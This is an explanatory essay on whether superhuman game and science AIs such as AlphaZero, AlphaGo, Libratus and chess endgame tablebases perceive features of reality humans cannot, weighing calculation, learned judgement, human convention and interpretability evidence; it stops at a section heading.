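# Whether superhuman AI strategies reveal features of reality that humans cannot perceive or understand

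## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person, and AI systems now also produce proofs, drug candidates and predictions that specialists did not foresee. A system is *superhuman* at a task if it does better than the best people on a stated measure. It can still make mistakes at that task and be poor at others. Some writers conclude from these successes that AI systems have found features of reality that people cannot perceive or understand. Others reply that the systems calculate further than people do, that people can learn the new ideas once they see them, or that some of the apparent insight is error.

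The best-known statement of the claim is *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 article in The Atlantic by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT. Their main example was AlphaZero, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that had taught itself chess and then beaten Stockfish, a champion chess program. They asked, "What was the reality it explored?" and counted this among the questions that nobody could yet answer.

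Two years later the question had become something close to an assertion. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) wrote in *The Age of AI* that an AI had "detected aspects of reality humans have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect". They were referring to the program MIT researchers used to find the antibiotic halicin, not to AlphaZero. They only ask which essential aspect of chess, unknown to human minds until then, AlphaZero had perceived. But they list the chess program, the antibiotic and the language model GPT-3 together as first steps in "unveiling previously imperceptible but potentially vital aspects of reality", so their claim rests partly on chess.

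The phrase "have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect" contains two claims. The first is nearly trivial, since every discovery turns up something that nobody had detected before. The second is about the limits of the human mind, and if it is true, people will have to accept or refuse some advice that they can never understand. Kissinger and colleagues hedge the second claim with "perhaps". They also report that chess players have since adopted AlphaZero's strategy and tactics in their own play, which is some evidence against it. And they concede that the successes are of different kinds. Some results were beyond what a human mind could calculate in a practical amount of time, some came from methods that people could study and understand afterwards, and some remained unexplained in 2021.

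### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and no other chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's core as a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings called parameters. This *policy and value network* takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, which is a rough guess at which moves are worth considering (the *policy*). It also outputs a number between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win that estimates how the game will end (the *value*).

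The network alone provides only estimates. Before each move, the program also runs a *tree search*, which examines possible lines of play one after another. At each step, it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, it uses the network's value estimate instead of following the line to checkmate, then goes back to try another line. It finally chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.

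The training is *self-play*: the program improves by playing games against itself. The parameters start out random, so the first games are random too. When a game ends, the rules give its result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters, written θ, so as to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's value v was a bad forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The third penalizes large parameters, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

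The second term trains the network to make a first guess closer to the search's choice, which is usually better. The next search then starts from a better guess and gets further. In later games, the network can therefore guess without searching what the program had to work out line by line in its early games.

*The Metamorphosis* treats AlphaZero's "very brief learning period" as one of the puzzles. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but it trained on millions of practice games generated by 5,000 specialised chips, far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

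DeepMind's later account of the program, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), also shows how much calculation goes into a move. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. According to the same account, a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves for a single decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and conventional chess engines tens of millions. So AlphaZero calculates much less than the engine it beat and much more than any person. How mysterious the program looks depends greatly on which of those two comparisons one has in mind.

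Results like these are usually given as an *Elo rating*, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 75 points, 10^(−75/400) is about 0.65, and 1/1.65 is about 0.61, so the stronger player should collect around 61 points from 100 games. The formula can also be used to calculate the rating gap from a score. In the 2018 match AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 0.57, which corresponds to a gap of only about 52 points. Draws are so common at this level that they compress the scale, as Silver and colleagues point out. An Elo rating summarises only results, so a gap of 52 points could come from deeper calculation, better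 ideas, or a weakness peculiar to the opponent.

### What the critics answered

Much of the published criticism is about the authors' motives and politics. Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, reviewing the book for The American Prospect (2021), called it "a false portrait of AI". They attribute the recent advances to data and computing power concentrated in a few large companies, and note that most of the book's examples come from Google or firms its parent company owns. (Halicin comes from MIT, where Huttenlocher is a dean.) This is a reason to read the book's enthusiasm with some care, but it has little bearing on whether AlphaZero found something that people cannot.

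Marc Rotenberg's review, *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* in Issues in Science and Technology (2021), objects that *The Age of AI* cites Immanuel Kant on the limits of human knowledge but neglects his demand that people use their own understanding. Rotenberg fears a step back from an age of reason to an age of faith. Kissinger and Schmidt seem to have developed a similar worry since then. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Genesis*, their later book with the technology consultant Craig Mundie, warns of a return to "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

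*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020), which predates the book, challenges the claim more directly. It examines how people talk about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and finds that they tend to present such systems as magical and beyond present science, but also as uncannily accurate. One of its cases is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol led commentators to speak of beauty and genius. The paper answers that the program was doing mathematical optimisation at a scale far beyond expert human play. This fairly describes how the program found its moves, and the formula above shows that it fits AlphaZero too, but the dispute is about what the program found. Optimisation can find a trick that any club player could learn, and presumably also something that nobody can follow.

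The replies that Mind Matters gathered in *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* get closer to the point, although one of them rests on a mistake. Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, argued that a program of this kind must follow its decisions all the way to the end to learn which scores best, so doubling the computing power lets it look only one decision further. AlphaZero estimates the value of positions so that it doesn't have to do this. Jonathan Bartlett's reply is better. He points out that chess has an enormous number of possible positions, most of them unexplored, and that a program that searches enough of them will find something new. Bartlett allows that AlphaZero may have a way of playing that works and that people cannot understand, but it may also have simply reached positions that nobody had explored.

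AlphaZero's openings provide some evidence for the deflationary reading. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), the program's play mostly agreed with human theory and revealed no secret shortcut to winning. Silver and colleagues had found that it independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings and played them often in training. If it had access to features of chess that humans cannot perceive, its play might be expected to diverge more. Some philosophers, however, defend a narrower version of the claim for other fields. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives guarded support to the idea that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded by discovering features too complex for people to understand. The same discussion dismisses talk of "alien intelligence" in language models as a dodge.

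### Perceiving, understanding and verifying

A *feature* is a property of an input, such as a chess position or an image, that helps to predict an outcome. To perceive a feature is to be able to tell whether it is there. Human chess players can see every piece on the board, so if AlphaZero has something they lack, it is a better grasp of what the visible arrangement implies. Two photographs, by contrast, can differ in ways too faint for the eye to detect. An argument that uses "perceive" for chess, molecules and images alike therefore changes its subject along the way.

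People can also understand things they cannot perceive. The microscope showed people things their eyes could not detect, and biologists then came to understand a good deal about them. Heimann argues in *The age of AI-ism* that nobody credits a microscope with a discovery, so nobody should credit an AI with one. That may be right about credit, but the microscope is still a decent precedent for AI revealing things humans cannot perceive, though a poor one for AI revealing things they cannot understand.

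To *understand* an answer is to see why it is right, well enough to predict, explain and handle new cases. To *verify* it is only to establish that it is right, using any tools one has reason to trust. The difference is most visible in mathematics. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why a theorem holds, from a certificate, which makes the theorem certain without showing anyone why. Gamburd was responding to a 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI released in September 2026. Proof-checking software had certified it, but when Gamburd wrote, no one had publicly reported reading it in full. Gamburd adds that people could presumably still read it. Only a proof that people could not read would support the strong claim.

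Four levels describe how far people get with something that a machine has found:

- *Overlooked*: nobody had noticed it, though people had everything they needed to do so. Many of the counterexamples that AI systems have found in mathematics seem to belong here; the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Gamburd quotes, puts them down to wide knowledge and a readiness to try unpromising paths.
- *Teachable*: people can learn it once shown. Some of the AlphaZero ideas that grandmasters studied for *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and described as "something new", are examples.
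- *Checkable only*: people can verify it but not understand it. Gamburd mentions a thirty-line machine proof in algebra in which a reader cannot follow any two consecutive lines.
- *Uncheckable*: people can neither verify nor understand it. Kissinger and colleagues imagine an AI that advises a head of state to sacrifice some citizens in order to save more. If nobody could follow the calculation, nobody could rerun the war to test it either.

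A level describes what people can check or explain at a given date. In 2021, halicin was only checkable, because a laboratory could confirm that it killed bacteria but nobody could say exactly why. A later explanation would make it teachable.

### Four explanations of a surprising success

Suppose a game-playing program makes a move that no expert expected, and the move turns out to be right. The most mundane explanation is *longer calculation*. Each step in the program's reasoning is ordinary, but there are too many for a person to work through. If so, the program should no longer find the move when researchers cut its search short, and an older engine with no learned judgement should find it given enough time. People who see the whole line should agree with every step and learn nothing they can apply to other positions. In a sense people cannot do what the program did, but they also cannot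 multiply a pair of thousand-digit numbers in their heads, and no one thinks that a calculator has access to hidden aspects of reality.

Alternatively, the program may have a *new concept*, a reusable piece of knowledge that helps whoever has it solve new cases. A real concept should help in many positions that look different from one another, and people who learn it should do better on positions they have never seen. Checking for this kind of transfer is a better test than switching off the search to see whether the network still prefers the move. Training copies the results of search into the network, so that preference may be earlier calculation in condensed form.

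Outside board games, the system may be using *a signal that people cannot see*. Campolo and Crawford note that a network may recognise faces accurately without any reference to eyes, noses or mouths. Researchers can test for such a signal by changing the input. The system's accuracy should fall if they remove only the suspected signal, and people should begin to succeed at the task if the signal is magnified until they can see it.

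The last possibility is that the success comes from *a quirk of the data or the scoring*, in which case there was no insight to explain. Networks often learn to rely on accidental features of their data, such as the backgrounds of training photographs, and Bartlett warned in Mind Matters that opaque models often fit noise. If the success is a quirk of this kind, it should disappear on data from another source or under a different measure of success. In chess the rules fix the score, so a test would vary the opponent instead, because a program that has only played itself may have strategies that work only against similar players.

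One success can have several of these causes at once. Even confirming that an AI used a new concept, or a signal people can't perceive unaided, wouldn't show that the feature is beyond human reach, since people might learn the concept or build an instrument to detect the signal. Better evidence would be a success that holds up on new cases and from which able people, with the best teaching available, repeatedly fail to learn anything they can use. That would still only show that people have failed so far, and a better teacher could change the result.

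## What lies behind moves that no expert foresaw?

The usual example of a machine producing an idea that no person would comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. People have had ten years to study AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, so it is a good first case for asking whether such moves come from longer calculation or from something else.

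### Move 37

The move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, as saying that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth, where the move seems to give the opponent territory along the side instead of squeezing it.

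Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In the LessWrong forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, a viewer recalls that the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his display board and then moved it, because he thought it had to be wrong there. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and lost the game. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

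DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a person playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that they took this probability from one of AlphaGo's networks, which had learned to imitate people from about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. The figure is therefore an estimate of what strong online players would do, not a count of how often professionals had tried such a move. Google reported the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. Since Lee found that move during a match, such odds can't show that a move is beyond human reach.

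Explanations came quickly. On 10 March, the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) pointed out in a blog post, *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, that the shoulder hit made AlphaGo's oddly early move 15 work after all, and that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in that area. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a more recent account from a Go teaching site, adds that the stone connected distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups at once and prepared later attacks. Any club player can follow these explanations, but it is less clear whether they would help one find the next such move. One sceptic in the LessWrong discussion dismisses them all as just-so stories, told once people knew the move had worked.

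The most informative comment in that discussion is by someone who says they are the main developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. According to this developer, the sequences that follow move 37 are not complicated and lead to obvious shapes, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be good to have over the next 50 to 100 moves. The developer doubts that any person or program could settle that by brute calculation, or that anyone could put the judgement into useful words. Professionals who have a better feel for such positions today would have acquired it mainly by practising with Go programs and against people who play like the programs.

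The developer also thinks that the move mattered less than its reputation suggests. Silver says that it "ended up winning the game", but modern programs hardly change their evaluation of the position over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. So it was a very good move, but one among several. The commentators' mistake was to believe that a fifth-line shoulder hit had to be bad.

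### Corner sequences, sacrifices and overbets

AlphaGo studied human games before playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, so researchers could see which human ideas it would arrive at anyway. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked its *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries. The sequence it played most often was weak after 10 hours of training, but by 47 hours it was one that human professionals also use. AlphaGo Zero later switched to a variation of that sequence that professionals did not know. Silver has since said in the interview that it found all the human joseki before discarding some, though the paper documents only five.

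AlphaGo Zero also learned things in an odd order. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero grasped them only late in training. A person can see where a ladder is going after a few moves because the pattern repeats, whereas a network that starts from random play apparently finds territory and influence easier to learn.

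Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the player built on it within its first 24 hours of training. Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength must therefore come from positions where the best move isn't the one an expert would play.

Experts can still understand moves that they did not foresee. DeepMind described one AlphaGo departure from standard play in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of corner sequences. AlphaGo often let its opponent build a strong wall facing the centre and took territory in return, a trade most players would have refused. Its follow-up move showed that the wall was worth less than it looked and could even become a target. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, soon played the line in a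 tournament and won. One win is weak evidence of the line's true value, but Kim evidently understood enough of the idea to rely on it in a tournament game.

In chess, AlphaZero became known for giving up pawns or pieces when, often for many moves, the only return was more active pieces or a cramped opponent. It also became known for advancing the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. Human players already knew both ideas, but AlphaZero was surprising in how readily it rated them worthwhile.

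Poker is a different case because players cannot see each other's cards. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and colleagues, beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. In another interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that people facing a $100 pot would usually bet between $25 and $100, and perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. The professionals lost even though, at the end of each day, they received a log of every hand it had held.

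The reason such *overbets* can work takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the pot is P, one player bets B, and the opponent holds a hand that beats a bluff and nothing else. The opponent has to pay B for a chance to win P + B. If no further betting follows, calling breaks even when the probability of a bluff is

B / (P + 2B)

When a player bets $100 into a pot of $100, one third of those bets can be bluffs, or one bluff for every two strong hands. When the bet is $10,000 into the same pot, the share rises to 0.4975, or almost one bluff for every strong hand. An opponent with a good but not unbeatable hand then faces a nearly even gamble for a huge sum. Brown remembers professionals taking five minutes over such decisions.

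Top players could have worked this out, and some surely had. But Brown says they mostly ignored overbetting because they associated it with bad players who go all in for no reason. The hard part is choosing when to overbet and with which hands, and for this Libratus used an enormous amount of computation that no person could repeat. The professionals still learned the general idea, and Brown reports that overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes games.

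People may also understand a machine's strategy and decline to use it. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a board game in which players command European powers before the First World War and may not talk to one another, Meta's program Diplodocus tended to play Germany as a naval power. That left Germany's western border vulnerable to France, but France usually didn't attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Meta's Diplomacy programs, suspects that experienced players, himself included, would get better average results by copying this opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. His play and the program's differ here mainly in how much risk they involve.

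### Seeing or calculating

AlphaZero searched before every move, although a Stanford researcher told The Ringer in 2018 that it was "not searching" and learned just as a human would. Researchers can measure how much the search adds by switching it off.

Silver and colleagues did this for AlphaGo Zero. In an internal tournament with five seconds per move, they included a player that used only the network and always chose the move with the highest probability. The ratings came out as follows:

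| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, but the difference is clearly vast. Against the version that beat Lee, the network alone should score about 2 points in 100 games. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 at over 1,500 points above the best human players, which would place those players a little below 3,700 and the network alone well below them. This comparison is rough because ratings for people and programs come from different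 sets of games, but it appears that AlphaGo Zero's network was not superhuman without search.

These numbers don't show that calculation supplied the entire superhuman margin, because search without a good network is weak. Pachi, an older program, used the same general kind of tree search without deep networks, and Dean notes that it rarely beat the strongest amateurs. AlphaGo's self-trained policy network, choosing moves without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi. A Go game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. No program can follow more than a tiny fraction of that tree to the end, so the quality of the search depends on the judgement that guides it and scores the positions where it stops.

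Another experiment by Silver and colleagues shows how much that judgement contributes. They kept the search method and the thinking time fixed, trained several network designs on the same games, and compared the resulting players. One design improvement added over 600 points, and a second added around 600 more. Part of the second gain came from greater speed, which lets a program search more in the same time, but Silver and colleagues attribute more of it to the network having learned better. A better network therefore adds about 1,200 points when the kind of search is fixed, compared with the roughly 2,100 that search adds to a fixed network. The two gains depend on each other, so it makes no sense to divide 5,185 points between seeing and calculating.

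A rating is an average over whole games, so it may not show where the surprising moves came from. According to KataGo's developer, modern Go programs are far better than people at judging calm positions, where many moves are plausible and differ only slightly in value. They are weaker at long, sharp sequences that require exact calculation. They are still better than people at those on average, but professionals occasionally outcalculate them, while the developer says it is unheard of for a person to beat them through better judgement. The developer also says that many of the unexpected moves come straight from the network, and the search then weeds out the blunders. If this is right, much of what search adds to the rating could come from removing mistakes, and the strange good moves could owe more to the network.

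Move 37 itself doesn't fall neatly on either side. AlphaGo's search chose moves to examine much as AlphaZero's does, by adding an estimate of each move's value to a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability that the network gave the move beforehand and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. For an untried move with P = 0.0001, the bonus is proportional to 0.0001. A move with P = 0.25 starts with a bonus 2,500 times as large, which falls to the same level only after the search has tried that move 2,499 times. A move that the imitation network rated at 1 in 10,000 thus had very little chance of attention unless the value estimate spoke strongly for it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* makes this point, and adds that the estimate came partly from AlphaGo's value network and partly from quick simulated games played to the end. In 2016, then, AlphaGo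 needed search to find the move, but what the search relied on was largely a judgement about who stood better.

A recent KataGo network, by contrast, gives the same move a probability of about 25% before any search. Self-play has trained the network to suggest immediately a move that AlphaGo needed search to find. What makes the move good doesn't depend on how a program finds it.

Chess networks can play very well without search. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, mentions a large 2024 network from DeepMind researchers that reached grandmaster level by choosing its moves directly from its output. Grandmaster level isn't superhuman, but it's remarkable for a player that never tries out a move. But the network learned from positions that the engine Stockfish had scored by searching, so its training drew on a great deal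 of calculation.

### Calculation inside the network

So far, "without search" has meant that no separate program steps through possible moves. The network might still do something similar internally. It passes a position through many layers of computation before producing an answer, and some of those layers could be computing what happens next.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They chose tactical puzzles with one best line of play, in which the right first move is hard to recognise without considering the moves that follow. They used *activation patching*, in which researchers run a network on two versions of an input, copy a piece of internal activity from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. Leela's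 network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board, so they could do this one square at a time. The answer changed little for most squares, but it changed a lot for the squares where pieces would land later in the best line.

The researchers also traced how information moved between squares. Cutting a single connection between two relevant squares disproportionately lowered the probability the network gave to the correct move. This is better evidence than a correlation, because interfering with what the network had apparently computed about future moves made its answer worse.

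Jenner and colleagues spell out the limits of their finding. They didn't identify the exact procedure that the network uses, and they selected positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. They also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is what search normally means. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same kind of network does consider more than one line. It can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but the extent varies greatly between positions.

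Leela's network can find the solution to a puzzle by looking ahead, then lose it before reaching its final answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where this happens and concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's habits about which moves tend to be good, can override the look-ahead.

Stronger play is also not just a matter of looking further ahead. Maia-3, the network in Litman's study, imitates human chess players and has a setting for how strong a player to imitate. Litman changed only this setting, from 700 to 2,500 Elo, and switched off small parts of the network one at a time to see which mattered for a given move. At higher settings, the important computation took place later in the network. For forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, its average position moved 0.5 to 0.9 layers later in the eight-layer network. But the shift was not clearly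 larger for puzzles with a checkmate in three moves than for those with a checkmate in one, and it appeared even for blunders. So higher skill settings use more stages of processing, but the extra stages don't simply correspond to looking more moves ahead.

These experiments weaken the argument that a network that finds a brilliant move with no search must have directly perceived something people cannot. It may have worked out several moves in the fraction of a second before it answered. But a network that does some calculating inside may still rely mostly on patterns, and there is evidence that Leela both calculates and uses patterns.

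### How much of the surprise each explanation covers

Longer calculation is a large part of why these programs win, but it explains little of why these particular moves astonished people. The sequences after move 37 were short enough for professionals to work out, and the principle behind overbetting fits in one formula. Calculation matters more in deciding exactly which poker hands to overbet, and it probably explains more in sharp chess positions than in the calm Go positions that produced most of the talk about alien play.

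Human convention seems to me to be the wrong thing to leave out of such lists, and it rarely appears on them.

Experts had learned that a shoulder hit in Go belongs on the third or fourth line, that only bad poker players overbet, and that a sensible Diplomacy player keeps Germany's armies at home. These rules save time and are usually right, but they also stopped good players from examining moves they could have understood. Much of the surprise therefore belongs to the *overlooked* level, and a program that had never learned the rules could break them without any special perception.

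The remaining element is judgement, such as knowing when the fifth-line shoulder hit is worth playing or how long a player can wait to get something back for a sacrificed pawn. This is the best candidate in these games for something that people lack. Players can see every stone and piece, so the judgement doesn't depend on a hidden signal, and professionals seem able to acquire some of it through practice even when nobody can state it as a rule. The KataGo developer places it on a continuum with human skill. Programs are better at it than top professionals, much as top professionals find moves that strong amateurs would not consider.

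## Can a strategy be perfect and still too complicated to understand?

AlphaGo and AlphaZero estimate who is winning, and their estimates can be wrong. But computers have worked out the exact result of every chess position with only a few pieces left, and an *endgame tablebase* lists these results along with the best moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that a tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer, while an ordinary chess engine finds strong moves in any position but can't guarantee them.

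A tablebase is a list of chess positions with the correct answer for each. It has no neural network, no judgement and no ideas about chess. So if strong players can't make sense of its moves, the reason can't be that it perceives something they don't.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build these tables by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from finished games and works back. Take king and queen against king and rook, where White has the queen:

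1. List every legal arrangement of the four pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark each position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark each position in which White has a move that leads to one of those. White wins these in one move.
4. Find the positions in which Black has legal moves but every one of them leads to a marked win for White. Black can't escape, so mark these as lost.
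5. Return to step 3 with the newly marked positions. Each round finds wins that take one move longer.
6. Stop when a round finds nothing new, and do the same for Black's wins. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

If White captures the rook, only three pieces remain, so the programmers need the smaller tables first. But promoting a pawn changes the material without reducing the number of pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, the announcement of a new tablebase on a free chess site, explains that endings without pawns therefore have to come first, then those with one pawn, and so on.

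A patient beginner could check any single entry in a tablebase against the entries one move away, but nobody could check them all by hand. Queen against rook has about 4 million positions, and the table for two bishops against a knight has about 121 million entries. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army, knew of only one way to validate such a table, which was to build another from scratch and compare the two. This establishes that the answers are right but doesn't explain why, so a tablebase is a very clear example of the *checkable only* level.

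### Experts against the table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a table of moves for the chess ending of queen against rook at a conference in Toronto. The queen wins from almost every starting position, and masters can ordinarily win with it against any human opponent. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes how Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the queen against the table and repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was a win for the queen. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the table's moves separated them whenever that delayed defeat the longest. When Berliner and Day asked what the strategy was, the only available answer was that the moves were in the table.

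Some of their trouble probably came from convention, as with the fifth-line shoulder hit in Go. Human defenders conventionally keep the king and rook together. A stricter test of how hard the table is to understand gives an expert time to prepare.

John Roycroft, who edited a magazine about chess endgames, took such a test and described it in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). He had already shown that a person can master some of these tables by playing every move perfectly when researchers tested him on winning positions with rook against knight. For the new experiment he chose two bishops against a knight because he wanted an ending too complex for an unaided specialist to master. Players had assumed that this ending was generally a draw until Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from all but a few positions, in up to 66 moves.

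Roycroft studied the ending privately for months with very little access to the table. He then won eight of ten test positions, but his play was only 38% as efficient as the table's, measured by length. In the second part of the experiment, he could look up the best moves in any position and the number of moves still to go as often as he liked. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that Roycroft could not master the entire ending but had achieved at least partial mastery.

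Roycroft's own description of a perfect win shows where his mastery ended. He divided the win into five phases. White first frees a trapped piece, and Black then retreats to a defensive formation near a corner that two analysts had published in 1851. In the third phase, White forces the black king out through one of only four known positions. Roycroft could explain these three phases and the fifth, the last dozen moves, in which Black loses the knight. The fourth phase lasts more than 20 moves, which he could find in no textbook and described as marked by "excruciating slowness and mystery".

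Donald Michie, the chief scientist of the Turing Institute in Glasgow, went on to look for what he called *ultra-complex domains* in a project for the US Army. These are problems so complex that experts have no effective concepts for them and can't construct any. The project's candidate was the chess endgame of queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent a single line of perfect play, a win in 71 moves, to thirteen chess masters and endgame analysts. The project report calls all thirteen grandmasters, though its list marks only four as such. Roycroft asked them to describe the main features of the line, and three replied.

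Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the other ten had not replied because the complexity of the problem awed them. Perhaps it did, but the invitation came by post and asked for demanding work, and busy people ignore such requests for many reasons. The three replies are therefore better evidence than the lack of a response from the others.

One master found the play very hard to understand and saw no phases in it. Another divided it into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third placed the breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60. The manoeuvres he picked out were all familiar to players, but he couldn't see how a player would find them in the right order, and he suspected that there was no organised pattern to find. He wrote that players invent phases to explain such a win, and he questioned whether the phases are really there.

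Three readers of one line can't settle that. People may divide a real process at different points, as historians do when they divide the past into periods. But the third reader found only familiar manoeuvres, which is better explained by longer calculation than by a new concept.

Michie hoped a computer could do better by extracting concepts from a table and teaching them to people. By the end of 1988 his colleagues had a program called CIGOL that formed new concepts from examples. They tested it on which positions with a king and rook against a king are legal. From two examples it formed the concept of adjacent rows, which is one part of the rule that the kings may not stand next to each other. This was an advance in machine learning, but still far from extracting the concepts needed for the endgames with the queen and bishops.

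### The human window

Michie and Johnston explained why a table can be so unhelpful by comparing memory with calculation. A program can store every answer, which takes a huge memory and almost no calculation. Or it can store little more than the rules and work out each answer by looking ahead, which takes little memory and a huge amount of calculation. People can do neither. The *human window* is the narrow range between these extremes where people can manage both the memory and the calculation.

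*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, draws the same distinction in slightly different terms. A person could use a printed table like a telephone directory, but the entries give no reasons. A person can understand a program that consists only of the rules and a search, but can't carry it out. A strategy is in the human window if people can both understand it and carry it out. For queen against rook, van Emden and Vellino suggest dividing the win into a sequence of smaller goals, each within reach of a short search.

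Michie and Johnston also estimated that a person takes in about 30 bits of information a second, holds about seven items in short-term memory and can have stored around 10 billion bits by the age of 50. The table for two bishops against a knight takes up nearly a billion bits, so learning it by heart would use about a tenth of a lifetime's memory and require a year of reading without sleep. The estimates date from 1984, and Michie and Johnston allowed for errors of around 50%, but the size of the task shows why Roycroft looked for principles instead.

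Some chess endings can be played using a few precise concepts that people can understand, instead of a very large table of positions. With a king and rook against a lone king, White can keep shrinking the rectangle that the enemy king can move in, which chess programmers call its "room". *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) applies a strategy based on this idea to all 175,168 positions with White to move.

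King and pawn against king is harder to summarise, even though it also has only three pieces. *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) notes that in about three quarters of White's wins with Black to move, White only has to run the pawn up the board. The other wins include positions where one natural king move wins and another draws. Programmers who tried to write a complete set of rules kept finding exceptions, however many rules they added.

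Michie and Johnston worried that engineers would build such tables for purposes more important than chess. Memory was rapidly getting cheaper, and a table that paired situations with actions could one day help run an air traffic control system, a nuclear power station or an air defence network. If the system then did something as strange as separating the king and rook, its supervisors would have to decide, with no help from the table, whether they were watching a fault or a brilliant move. Michie and Johnston concluded that designers should accept some loss of performance to get systems whose decisions people can follow and dispute.

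Van Emden and Vellino recount a case from the 1970s in which supervisors faced this problem, although the machine used mathematical models rather than a table. The steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned not to, they failed to intervene when they should have.

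### What players have taken from the tables

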